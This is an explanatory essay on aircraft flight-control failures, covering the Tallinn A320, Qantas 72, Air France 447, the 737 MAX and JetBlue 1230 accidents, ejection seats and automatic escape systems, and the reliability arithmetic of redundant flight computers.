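Five seconds after ELAC 2 dropped out, a repeating chime sounded and a red message on the main display showed that only manual pitch trim remained. The elevators locked at neutral. The instructor took control from the student and held the sidestick almost fully back for 14 seconds, with no effect on pitch. The aircraft still left the ground because it was accelerating with the stabiliser slightly nose-up. It reached 48 feet, then sank after the crew briefly reduced thrust and partly retracted the flaps. Its engines struck the runway and it bounced into a steep climb.

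The safety pilot read the message aloud while the aircraft was climbing. The crew first used the trim wheel 36 seconds after the warning. By then the nose was about 20 degrees up, and the aircraft climbed to 1,590 feet before diving to 596 feet. A little over a minute after the warning, the instructor had steadied the aircraft at about 1,200 feet and 155 knots, using the trim wheel and thrust to control pitch and the sidestick to control roll.

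The right engine was on fire, but the crew kept both engines running as long as they could and flew straight back to the runway. Both engines failed on the approach. The engines drive the pumps that supply the stabiliser's hydraulic pressure, so the backup should have failed too. The instructor remembered still having some pitch control, perhaps because the airflow was turning the right engine fast enough to drive its pump. The aircraft landed hard, 150 metres short of the runway, burst its tyres and veered off to the side. Everyone got out, but the aircraft was beyond repair.

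The Tallinn accident is strong evidence that a crew can fly a damaged A320 by its trim wheel, even if they have never practised for the situation, but weaker evidence that a crew can take over at once. Nobody used the wheel, which still worked, until after the aircraft had hit the ground, and a slightly different impact could have killed everyone on board.

Airbus later prohibited in-flight resets after this ELAC fault and began changing the software in both kinds of computer.

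### Qantas 72 and Air France 447

The Airbus A330 uses similar control laws, and two A330 accidents began with false measurements at cruising altitude. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false values. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how these values reached the controls.

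The flight computers normally averaged the angle of attack from the first two of three units. If either value differed greatly from the other two, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This method handled single spikes but failed when two arrived 1.2 seconds apart. The computers then responded to a false angle of attack by pushing the nose down.

The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 150 feet in that time and 690 feet before he had it climbing again. The movement threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling, injuring at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. A milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and again the sidestick had no effect at first.

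The crew then flew for about 47 minutes and landed at Learmonth. Stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, and fault messages scrolled too fast to act on. The captain saw that the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so he used those instead of his own. He noticed that the automatic trim had stopped, and trimmed by hand. The crew believed they were in direct law when the aircraft was in alternate law, but the mistake did no harm because the captain was already trimming by hand, as direct law requires.

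The crew recovered skilfully, but the circumstances also helped. The false command lasted less than two seconds, the aircraft was high, and the weather was clear. Even so, no pilot could have acted in time to prevent the injuries.

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, making its airspeed readings false. Its angle-of-attack readings were still valid. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the autopilot disconnected at 35,000 feet and the aircraft went into alternate law. The airspeed reading on the captain's side was false for only 29 seconds. The aircraft would have kept flying if the crew had roughly maintained its attitude and thrust.

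Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet and lost speed. In alternate law, the flight controls no longer prevented a stall. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall or tried to recover from it. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

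The design made the stall harder to recognise. Without automatic trim, a stable aircraft tends to drop its nose as it slows, and the pilot has to pull harder to hold it up. Here the automatic trim still worked in alternate law, and it moved the stabiliser from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up as the co-pilot pulled. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the system then treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so lowering the nose could seem to have caused the problem even though it was the correct action.

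The Qantas captain, flying over Western Australia, could check his false stall warnings against two steady sets of instruments and a visible horizon. The Air France crew's stall warnings over the Atlantic were correct, but at first the crew had neither of these checks. They were as surprised as the pilots who mishandled unexpected stalls in simulators.

### The 737 MAX accidents

The Boeing 737 MAX's control column moves the elevators through cables and hydraulics rather than fly-by-wire, so the pilots seemed to have manual control all the time. But its larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled at high angles of attack, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which turned the stabiliser nose-down when a single sensor showed a high angle.

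MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second for up to 9.26 seconds, a maximum of 2.5 degrees. The pilot could stop it with the electric trim switches on the column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack. Unless the pilot fully reversed each movement, the remainders added up, and the stabiliser could eventually overpower the elevators.

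This happened to Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. The left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed the nose back up for shorter periods. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim, turned the trim wheel by hand and reached their destination.

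On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also switched off MCAS, but they could not turn the manual trim wheel. The cut-out switches had disabled the pilots' electric trim as well as MCAS, so the wheel was the only way to move the stabiliser, which was already well out of position. The aircraft was flying at about 340 knots with its engines still near take-off thrust. Aerodynamic force grows with the square of speed, so the air pushed on the tail nearly twice as hard as it would have at 250 knots. Pulling back on the column to hold the nose up added to the load on the stabiliser mechanism. The crew apparently turned the electric trim back on, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

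Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give this crew's actions. The Ethiopian final report of 2022 concentrated on MCAS, while the American National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the BEA objected that it gave too little attention to the crew's handling of speed and thrust. Both views could be right, since lower thrust would have made the wheel easier to turn, but a backup is poor if it works only when a startled crew also controls the speed.

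Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond were a separate weakness. Indonesia's investigators concluded in 2019 that these assumptions followed industry guidelines but were wrong. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB found that Boeing had simulated unwanted MCAS movements without the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that the accepted figure for a pilot's response time was four seconds, although one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. MCAS moves the stabiliser by about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and completes its full movement of 2.5 degrees within ten.

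### The JetBlue A320 in October 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces the NTSB's records, the aircraft lost about 100 feet of altitude, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa without further trouble.

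The pilots did not have to take over when a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down near Tampa on 30 October 2025. According to BEA's preliminary notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and likely occurred while one flight-control computer (ELAC) was replacing the other. JetBlue's report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, identified ELAC 2 as faulty and confirmed that the autopilot stayed on. According to the Estonian Safety Investigation Bureau, a change of computer should normally cause no more than a small jerk of the control surfaces.

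In a preliminary assessment, Airbus identified a concern with the design of the ELAC software and called it a possible contributing factor. On 28 November it sent instructions to airlines, and European and American regulators made them compulsory the same day. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that the European order required airlines to fit unaffected ELACs to the A319, A320 and A321 families. On most aircraft, this meant reloading an earlier version of the software. When the article appeared, fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the work.

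The NTSB's published account describes the investigation as ongoing and gives no probable cause. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the computers. Passengers who are suing JetBlue and Airbus dispute this, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. They point out that the French notice mentions a change of computers but not radiation, and they allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault during such changes. No court has tested that allegation yet. Both explanations could be true, because corrupted data could have led to the change of computers.

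The ATSB considered whether a radiation strike triggered Qantas 72's false data but found too little evidence to decide, and investigators may never be able to prove one. Airlines could still remove the vulnerable software without knowing the trigger.

### Should a pilot always be able to override the automation?

Many pilots and engineers hold that a person must always be able to overrule the computer, because designers cannot foresee every failure and a computer will act on false data as forcefully as on correct data. Boeing's fly-by-wire 777 follows this principle. Its protections make the controls heavier near a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it. Qantas 72 supports this view, since the captain was right about the aircraft but his sidestick had no effect for two seconds.

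Airbus's normal law rests on the opposite argument, that a frightened pilot may pull too hard and a firm limit lets them use the aircraft's full performance without stalling or breaking it. When US Airways flight 1549 lost both engines over New York in January 2009, its A320 was still in normal law. The NTSB found in its 2010 report that the captain could pull the sidestick fully back just before landing on the Hudson River without risking a stall, but also that the control law had reduced his final nose-up command. Air France 447 is a stronger case for protection, because a working limit on the angle of attack would have opposed the input that stalled the aircraft.

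Neither principle covers all of these accidents. The 737 MAX pilots could override MCAS, and did so repeatedly, but it kept reactivating. It matters more how strongly and for how long the automation can act on one faulty sensor, and whether the crew has a simple way to disconnect it. Boeing's redesigned MCAS can still resist a pilot's mistake, but it compares two sensors, acts only once for each high-angle-of-attack event, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter with the column.

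At Tallinn, the instructor could override the computers by holding the trim wheel, as the design intended. The trouble began because the computers did not detect that he had done so. An override therefore needs enough force to overcome the computers and a reliable way to signal to them that a person is using it.

### What made recovery practical

| Flight | Control the crew still had | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
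| A320 at Tallinn, 2018 | Trim wheel and thrust for pitch; sidestick for roll | Landed; aircraft beyond repair |
| Qantas 72, 2008 | Sidestick, after about two seconds; manual trim | Landed; at least 119 injured |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Sidestick in alternate law; thrust | Crashed |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | Column; electric trim; cut-out switches; trim wheel | Crashed |
| Ethiopian 302, 2019 | Column; thrust; a trim wheel too heavy to turn | Crashed |
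| JetBlue 1230, 2025 | All normal controls, but the autopilot recovered first | Landed; 22 minor injuries |

All six aircraft were stable enough to fly without fast computer corrections. That stability gave the crews seconds or minutes that an X-29 pilot would not have had, but it was not enough by itself to save an aircraft. The Qantas and Tallinn crews could use the time because the fault was no longer counteracting their inputs. The Lion Air crew had more controls available than the Tallinn crew, but the automation undid much of what they gained.

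The remaining control also has to work under the loads that the failure creates. The A320's trim wheel controls hydraulic motors, which supply the force to move the stabiliser. On the 737, the pilot has to supply that force by hand, and the wheel was hardest to turn when the aircraft was fast and badly out of trim. But the A320's wheel depends on hydraulic pressure, a weakness that nearly affected the Tallinn crew when both engines stopped.

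Telling the crew which control still works can matter as much as providing it. The A320's red message gave the right action, but 32 seconds passed before anyone read it aloud. The instructor was pulling on a sidestick that no longer worked, and the safety pilot, who wasn't flying, broke the deadlock. On Air France 447, two and later three pilots were in the cockpit, but the warning that identified the problem was intermittent, and none of them acted on it.

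## Ejection seats and other means of escape

Everyone on board an airliner depends on the aircraft to survive. An ejection seat lets a pilot survive without the aircraft, which is why the F-22 pilot at Nellis lived through a failure that nobody could have corrected in the air. A pilot still has to eject while there is enough height and time for the seat to work.

### From the handle to the parachute

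The pilot starts the sequence by pulling a handle, usually between the legs. Explosives throw off the canopy on some aircraft, while an explosive cord cuts through it on the F-35. A catapult then drives the seat up its rails, and a rocket under the seat carries it clear of the tail. At high speed, a small drogue parachute steadies and slows the seat before the main parachute opens.

The ACES II is the seat in the American A-10, F-15, F-16, F-22, B-1 and B-2, according to ASDNews' *Collins Aerospace Selected by Boeing to Provide Aces II* (2025). Its approximate times, in seconds after the catapult fires, are:

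| Step | At low speed | At high speed |
|---|---|---|
| Drogue parachute opens | Not used | 0.2 |
| Main parachute leaves its container | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Seat releases the pilot | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| Main parachute is fully open | 1.8 | 2.8 |

Removing the canopy first adds a few tenths of a second. Two-seat aircraft also need a delay between ejections so that the crew do not collide. In the A-29, a light attack aircraft, the rear seat leaves after 0.2 seconds and the front seat after 0.4.

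The pilot controls none of these steps after pulling the handle. An electronic sequencer measures speed and height and sets the timing. The F-35's sequencer has five modes, according to The Ejection Site's *Martin-Baker Mk US16E Seat*. The same seat inflates cushions beside the neck and above the head, because the airflow can wrench a pilot's helmet upwards.

### The limits of height, speed and attitude

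A seat's envelope is the range of conditions in which it should save its occupant. A "zero-zero" seat works at zero height and zero speed, so a pilot can eject from a parked aircraft. For the F-35's seat, Martin-Baker's *US16E 2026 Data Sheet* (2026) limits this claim to when the aircraft is "in near level attitude", and gives a maximum speed of 600 knots and a ceiling of 50,000 feet. Older seats had narrower limits. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes one that needed a speed of 50 knots on the ground.

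The force of the air sets the upper speed limit for ejection. At 600 knots near sea level, the air presses on an ejecting pilot with almost six tonnes of force per square metre, nine times as much as at 200 knots.

At low height, the aircraft's own movement matters most. The seat starts with whatever downward speed the aircraft has, and it fires towards the cockpit roof, which may not be upwards. If drag is ignored, the height needed is roughly

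h = (v − u cos φ)t + ½gt²

Here v is the aircraft's sink rate, u is the speed at which the seat leaves the aircraft, φ is the bank angle, and t is the time until the parachute is open. A seat that can throw a person 30 metres into the air leaves at about 24 metres a second. With that speed and a time of 1.8 seconds, the formula gives:

| Aircraft's condition | Height needed (m) |
|---|---|
| Level, not sinking | None (27 to spare) |
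| Banked 90 degrees, not sinking | 16 |
| Level, sinking at 8,400 feet a minute | 50 |
| Upside down, not sinking | 59 |
| Upside down, sinking at 8,400 feet a minute | 136 |

These figures are too low for real use, because a parachute needs more height to slow the pilot after it opens. The Soviet K-36DM, another zero-zero seat, needs about 150 metres when the aircraft is upside down. The formula is still useful for working out the height lost to delay, which is 43 metres a second at a sink rate of 8,400 feet a minute.

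A pilot of the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force display team, ejected at that sink rate and walked out of hospital the next day, with dislocated vertebrae and ribs but no broken bones. Collins Aerospace's *ACES ejection seat helps pilot survive the unsurvivable* (2020) describes the conditions as being well outside the envelope. Collins makes the seat and had good reason to publicise this escape, and one case does not show how often such an ejection would succeed.

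### Survival and injury rates

Manufacturers publish the number of people their seats have saved. ASDNews gives more than 700 for the ACES family since 1978, and The War Zone gives 7,722 for all Martin-Baker seats. These totals leave out people who ejected and died, so they can't be used on their own to calculate a survival rate.

*USAF Ejection Statistics* (Parkin, 2022), a presentation by a US Air Force accident investigator, lists 72 ejections between the fiscal years 2012 and 2021, of which 66 people survived, or 92 per cent. Another slide lists 68 ejections, with the same six deaths. The survival rate for the ACES II seat from August 1978 to 2021 was similar, at 91 per cent (451 of 493). Six deaths are too few to estimate the recent death rate precisely, and they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 17 per cent.

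In the longer record, 93 per cent of people who ejected from F-16s survived, compared with 82 per cent of those who ejected from A-10s. This may be because the A-10 attacks ground targets from low altitude, but the figures do not separate ejections by altitude.

Pilots often say that late decisions are the main cause of death, but Parkin's slides give this only limited support. The slides give a cause for four of the six recent deaths: a collision with an object, windblast on a pilot whose head was to one side of the headrest, an electronic failure, and an ejection too close to the ground. However, the record leaves out everyone who died without pulling the handle, including the pilots who waited longest. It therefore measures how well seats work once someone has decided to use them, and undercounts deaths caused by delay.

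An electronic failure in 2020 showed that an escape system can have the same weakness as the aircraft. An F-16 pilot ejected at ground level at 129 knots. The seat's sequencer had three channels, and at least two had to agree before it could fire the parachute. Electrical noise had probably disabled one channel and another had failed, so the third could not fire the parachute alone. Requiring agreement helps prevent the parachute from opening at the wrong moment, but here it kept the parachute from opening when the pilot needed it.

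Many people who survive an ejection are badly hurt. Parkin describes all ten ejections in fiscal years 2020 and 2021, and three of the nine survivors had fractured vertebrae. One of the three had ejected from an F-15 that ran off the runway at only 50 knots. He was leaning on his left elbow when the seat fired, and one vertebra lost half its height. The man in the rear seat had only bruises and soreness.

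A lighter person also accelerates harder. In the older seat that FAS describes, the lightest pilots experienced 18 to 20 times the force of gravity and the heaviest 14 to 16. The ACES 5, a newer seat, adjusts its catapult to the occupant's weight. Defense Daily's *USAF Tests ACES 5 Ejection Seat Drogue Parachute Upgrade for T-7A* reports that the seat's maker aims for spinal injuries in fewer than 1 per cent of ejections, though only a long service record could confirm that rate.

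Ejection seats are also dangerous when nobody needs to eject. In 2024, the instructor in a T-6 trainer did not fully insert his seat's safety pin while the plane was taxiing after a flight. He was partly unstrapped when he accidentally pulled the ejection handle, and the seat threw him 100 feet up and killed him, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

### When the pilot has no time to pull the handle

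Some failures leave a pilot too little time even to decide to eject. The F-35B, the version that can land vertically, hovers on engine exhaust turned downwards at the back and a large fan behind the cockpit, which the engine drives through a shaft. If the shaft breaks, the fan stops holding up the front of the aircraft while the exhaust still holds up the back. Graham Tomlinson, a test pilot on the programme, said that in simulations the aircraft flipped nose-down in less than two seconds, according to The War Zone's *The F-35B Can Eject Its Pilot Automatically*. The older Harrier's thrust came from nozzles near its centre of gravity, so when its engine failed, it sank without tipping and the pilot usually had time to eject.

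After a failure of this kind, the seat has to fire within 0.6 seconds, but a typical pilot takes two seconds to react to an ejection alarm, or one second if warned to expect it. These figures come from a forum copy of a 2011 lecture, *Synopsis of Lecture to RAeS Loughborough Branch on 08 Mar 2011*.

As a rough calculation, suppose the nose drops 90 degrees in two seconds with constant angular acceleration. It would drop 8 degrees in the first 0.6 seconds and 22 degrees in the first second. A pilot with normal reactions would eject horizontally, close to the ground.

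The F-35B therefore fires the seat automatically. Its flight control software compares the aircraft's nose-down angle and rate of rotation with limits set beyond what normal control inputs produce. The system is armed only in certain conditions, and the other two versions of the F-35 do not use it. Decades earlier, the Soviet Yak-38, which had separate lift engines behind the cockpit, automatically ejected the pilot if a lift engine failed or the aircraft rolled past 60 degrees.

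An automatic system can fail to fire when it should, or fire when it should not. The forum post *F35 seat* relays a Yakovlev test pilot's statement that the Soviet system had never failed. But an Aviation Safety Network entry, which the site marks as low in confidence, records that a Yak-38's system ejected its pilot unintentionally on 4 March 1976. He was unhurt, and the aircraft crashed. Both accounts could be true if the test pilot meant only that the seat had always fired when needed. When a failure leaves 0.6 seconds, some risk of a needless ejection is reasonable to accept, because a system that waited for the pilot's agreement would act too late.

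### The F-35B that flew on without its pilot

On 17 September 2023, an F-35B pilot ejected by hand from an aircraft that could still fly. Colonel Charles Del Pizzo was approaching Charleston, South Carolina, in cloud and heavy rain. He had 2,822 flying hours, but only 32 in the F-35B. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the F-35 Mishap* (2024) gives the sequence:

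| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:31:02 | The aircraft finishes converting to its short-landing mode |
| 13:32:05 | An electrical fault disables both main radios and the landing aids |
| 13:32:26 | The pilot, breaking off the approach, raises the landing gear |
| 13:32:46 | He ejects at 1,746 feet and 243 knots |
| 13:32:51 | The aircraft finishes converting back to its normal flight mode |

The pilot's helmet display and main cockpit display had probably failed at least three times. He had commanded the conversion back to normal flight and thought the aircraft was not responding. He could not see the ground or the horizon and did not know which instruments to trust.

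The flight manual defined an aircraft as out of control when it "fails to respond properly to pilot inputs", and told pilots to eject if this happened below 6,000 feet. The pilot ejected as the manual instructed, but the conversion was already under way and finished five seconds later. The automatic flight controls kept the empty aircraft steady. It climbed to 9,329 feet and flew for 11 minutes and 21 seconds before it hit a forest about 64 nautical miles away. Searchers took more than a day to find the wreckage.

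Investigators blamed pilot error but acknowledged that conditions were extremely challenging. They found that the pilot had followed an appropriate procedure for the emergency he believed he had, that the manual defined loss of control too broadly, and that the decision to eject was "ultimately inappropriate". These findings are compatible because a pilot can misjudge a situation and then follow the rule correctly. Albright (2025), a business-jet pilot who reviewed the case, quotes the investigators' proposed correction, which would limit the definition to an aircraft that does not respond properly in pitch, roll or yaw. A slow change of flight mode would then not count as loss of control.

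Albright thought the pilot should have checked the small standby display against his other instruments and given the conversion more time. But he also set out the case for "when in doubt, get out", a saying among fighter pilots. Many of them can name colleagues who died because they hesitated to eject.

Ejecting can give a pilot the best chance of survival even when the aircraft is probably controllable. Suppose that staying in an uncontrollable aircraft means certain death, with no later chance to eject, and that 8 per cent of ejections are fatal. Ejecting is then safer for the pilot whenever the chance that the aircraft is uncontrollable exceeds 8 per cent. The threshold is probably lower at a safe height, because the 8 per cent includes ejections outside the seat's safe operating limits. A pilot who follows this reasoning will sometimes abandon a controllable aircraft.

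The aircraft's long flight after the pilot ejected is weaker evidence against his decision than it seems. He could not have known it would keep flying, and even an aircraft that flies steadily on its own needs someone to land it. His wingman came out of the cloud at about 500 feet, with half a mile of visibility. The stronger evidence against ejecting is that the standby display was accurate and the backup radio partly worked, so he probably could have flown on and looked for somewhere to land.

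The investigation recommended no punishment (Graham, 2024, *2nd Marine Aircraft Wing releases command investigation into F-35B Lightning II mishap*). But the head of the Marine Corps removed Del Pizzo from command of a test squadron after reviewing the findings (Military.com, 2024, *Marine Corps Blames Pilot Error for Crash of Malfunctioning F-35*). If other pilots conclude that a mistaken ejection ends careers, some may wait longer to eject from an aircraft that really is out of control.

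### Rocket capsules and parachutes for whole aircraft

A crewed rocket usually has an escape system that carries the whole cabin to safety, so the crew don't have to eject individually. On 11 October 2018, about two minutes after the launch of Soyuz MS-10, a side booster struck the rocket's core as it separated. The escape system detected the failure and fired motors that pulled the capsule away. Aleksey Ovchinin and Nick Hague landed by parachute, unhurt. They had no way to fly the rocket by hand, so the designers had no reason to make the escape system wait for their decision.

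An automatic escape system can still need a human backup. In 1983, a fire on the launch pad burned through the wiring of another Soyuz before the system could act. Controllers sent the escape command by radio, and the capsule left seconds before the rocket exploded. The escape motors carried the two cosmonauts high enough for the parachute to open, as they must in any escape from the ground.

Some light aircraft carry a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft. In the four-seat Cirrus SR22, the pilot pulls a handle in the ceiling and a small rocket pulls out the parachute. The passengers need no training, and the aircraft comes down at about 1,700 feet a minute, roughly the speed reached in a fall from 4 metres. The parachute needs much more height than an ejection seat. Cirrus's handbook for early models lists a demonstrated height loss of about 400 feet from level flight and 920 feet from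 a one-turn spin. Just after take-off, the parachute may not have time to open.

Whole-aircraft parachutes do not scale well to airliners. To keep the same speed of descent, the canopy's area has to grow in proportion to the aircraft's weight. The SR22 weighs about 1.5 tonnes and has a canopy of about 2,400 square feet. A 65-tonne airliner would need a canopy more than 40 times as large, bigger than a football pitch, and it would have to survive opening at a far higher speed.

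Ejection seats are no better for passengers. The F-35's seat is designed for people who weigh between 103 and 245 pounds, wear a fitted harness and sit correctly. A trained pilot who ejected while leaning on one elbow broke his back. An airline could not prepare 180 passengers the way the US Navy prepares its crews. The Navy makes crews requalify every year, and training for a new type of seat must cover the decision to eject as well as the equipment, according to CNATRA's *Martin Baker US16LA-JPATS Low Speed Ejection Seat*.

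### Does an ejection seat justify a riskier aircraft?

People sometimes argue that designers can accept a higher chance of losing control of a fighter because the pilot can eject. The benefit to the pilot is real but limited. If c is the share of losses in which the pilot ejects, and s is the share of ejections that the pilot survives, the seat reduces the pilot's risk of death by a factor of

1 / (1 − cs)

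If nobody survives a loss of control without ejecting, the Air Force's recent survival rate of 92 per cent means that an ejection seat cuts the risk of death by a factor of 12 when every pilot ejects. The factor falls to less than 4 if one pilot in five never ejects. A designer who let losses of control become ten times as common would therefore lose most of the seat's benefit even if every pilot ejected. If one in five did not, pilots would be in more danger than in the original aircraft with no ejection seat.

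An ejection seat does not reduce the other losses, which would all become ten times as common. The F-35B that crashed near Charleston cost about $100 million. Clearing the site, which included removing more than 2,000 tons of soil, cost another $2.14 million. Nobody on the ground was hurt, but that was luck, because the aircraft flew 64 nautical miles across South Carolina with no pilot and a failed transponder. The pilot landed in someone's back garden.

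The Air Force has about one ejection for every 110,000 flight hours, but this rate does not measure how much loss of control the designers of its aircraft accepted, because crews also eject for other reasons. Of the ten ejections in 2020 and 2021, four were from aircraft that had run off the runway and one followed a loss of thrust. Parkin's summaries describe only one aircraft as out of control, the F-22 that crashed in Florida.

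In two cases, designers relied on escape for a failure that they could not make recoverable. The F-35B's seat ejects the pilot automatically if the lift-fan shaft breaks in the hover, because neither the pilot nor the flight computers could then control the aircraft. In the 1990s, the FAA accepted Cirrus's parachute, along with a wing designed to resist spinning, in place of the usual proof that a pilot could recover from a spin. Both decisions addressed a specific failure that the designers had also tried to make unlikely. People may not use the escape they have, however. Many Cirrus pilots died without pulling the parachute handle, and the company and owners' groups later trained pilots to pull it earlier.

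## Redundant computers and the safety rules behind them

Passengers in an airliner or an air taxi have no ejection seats. If their aircraft also needs computers to stay upright, as most electric air taxis do when they hover, the computers have to keep working through every failure that is at all likely. Engineers run several computers in parallel, compare their results, ignore any computer that goes wrong and keep a backup of a different design. The X-29 used all of these methods, and its engineers also recorded where the methods fell short.

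### How the X-29's computers agreed on a command

The X-29 had three identical flight control boxes. Each box held two digital processors, one to handle input and output signals and one to work out the control law (Earls and Sitz, 1989, *Initial Flight Qualification and Operational Maintenance of X-29A Flight Software*). Each box also held an analogue computer, which calculates with electrical circuits instead of a program.

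The three boxes synchronised 80 times a second and did most of their calculations at half that rate. Each box read its own sensors and sent the readings to the other two. All three then chose among the readings by the same rule, so they worked from the same numbers and should have reached the same answer. According to *Operational Viewpoint of the X-29A Digital Flight Control System* (Chacon and McBride, 1988), the boxes checked that their answers were identical, then exchanged them again as electrical signals, and a circuit sent the middle value to the actuators. As in the YF-16, this kept a single wild value from reaching the control surfaces.

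The system had little time to deal with a fault. At the X-29's worst growth rate, a deviation grew by about 12 per cent every fortieth of a second and doubled in about 0.15 seconds. The analogue computers therefore ran constantly alongside the digital ones, ready to take over.

Designers also have to decide how much disagreement between sensors counts as a fault. Working sensors never agree exactly, so a very tight limit makes the system reject good ones, while a loose limit lets a moderately wrong reading through.

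Redundant computers can disagree even when all their hardware works, as happened on the 44th flight of the AFTI/F-16, an experimental F-16. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, described the incident in *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems* (1993). The aircraft's three digital computers were not synchronised, so they sampled the sensors at slightly different moments. These small differences and sensor noise led each computer to declare the others failed. The analogue backup did not engage because the designers had not expected two computers to fail at the same moment. The pilot flew home on a single digital computer.

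### What happened as the X-29's computers failed

NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft* sets out the order in which the computers would take over.

| Failures so far | What flies the aircraft |
|---|---|
| None | Three digital computers |
| One digital computer | The two remaining digital computers |
| Two digital computers | Three analogue computers |
| Two digital computers and one analogue | The two remaining analogue computers |

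With only two digital computers left, a vote could no longer identify a faulty one, though continuous self-tests might. After a second digital failure, the system switched from digital control to the analogue computers.

The sequence in the table applies to failures of individual computers inside the boxes. Each box contained both kinds, so losing a whole box would remove one digital and one analogue computer. Losing two boxes would leave one of each, instead of the three analogue computers in the table. The design goal was also more modest than the table implies. Earls and Sitz say the aircraft was meant to return safely after any two subsystem failures.

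The analogue backup protected the aircraft against faults in the digital program. All three boxes ran the same program of about 29,000 instructions, so a mistake in it could have affected them all at once. The backup had no program, and it had its own three sets of rate gyros, which measure rotation, and its own three pressure sensors for airspeed.

A simpler backup can fly less well than the system it replaces. Trippensee and Lux reported that the X-29's first analogue backup used fixed gains, which restricted the aircraft's early flights to a limited range of speeds and heights. A later version adjusted its gains to the measured air pressure, and Chacon and McBride said it could recover the aircraft from anywhere in its permitted range. But except during take-off and landing, this version depended on the pressure sensors, which added another possible source of failure.

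The X-29 originally had a digital backup mode as well. The team removed it because they had to retest it with every new software version and decided the benefit did not justify the work.

### Was total failure as unlikely as a mechanical one?

According to NASA's fact sheet, the risk of total failure in the X-29's system was equivalent to the risk of mechanical failure in a conventional one. The fact sheet gives no figure for either risk.

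The two X-29 aircraft made roughly 400 flights without a loss, which is too few to establish how safe they were. If there are no failures in n flights, the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with the record (at 95 per cent confidence) is about 3/n. For the X-29, this is about one loss in 130 flights, which would be a terrible record for mechanical controls. The true rate was probably far lower.

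The claim is plausible if it refers only to computers breaking down one after another. Late in the first aircraft's flight programme, however, engineers found that the simulated aircraft could become unstable without such a series of failures. At certain flight conditions, an air-data error too small for the system's comparison to detect was enough to cause this. Until then, they had mostly tested failures in which a sensor's signal went to zero or to its maximum. They had not tested errors just under the detection limit, and Earls and Sitz recommended that other programmes do so.

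Before the first flight, government engineers found another weakness by testing the software in their own simulator. If one rate gyro's signal had dropped to zero undetected, certain failures of a second gyro could have caused the loss of the aircraft. The sensors were triplicated in both cases, but the system could not use that protection without identifying the failed sensor. NASA's comparison with mechanical controls is therefore best read as a design aim that the programme did not test.

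### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose that each of three channels has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in an hour of flight. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is

(10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹²

or one in a trillion. Now suppose that 1 per cent of a channel's failures have a cause that disables all the channels together. Reliability engineers call this share β. With p as the chance that one channel fails and n as the number of channels, the chance of losing them all is approximately

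P = βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

The first term is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶. The second is still about 10⁻¹², so it hardly matters.

| Channels | Share of failures with a common cause | Chance of losing all in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 10⁻⁴ |
| Three | None | 10⁻¹² |
| Three | 1 per cent | 10⁻⁶ |
| Four | 1 per cent | 10⁻⁶ |
| Three | 0.001 per cent | 10⁻⁹ |

The small fraction of failures that the channels share, β, makes total failure a million times more likely. Adding a fourth identical channel barely reduces that risk, so the designer gains more by reducing β.

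Even if the channels fail independently, the system achieves 10⁻¹² only if it isolates each bad channel as it fails. A majority vote goes wrong as soon as two of the three channels are faulty. There are three such pairs, so the chance is about 3p², or 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is 30,000 times higher. The calculation also assumes that every channel was working at the start of the hour. If a backup can fail unnoticed and mechanics check it every 100 hours, on average there is a 0.5 per cent chance that it has already failed when the crew need it.

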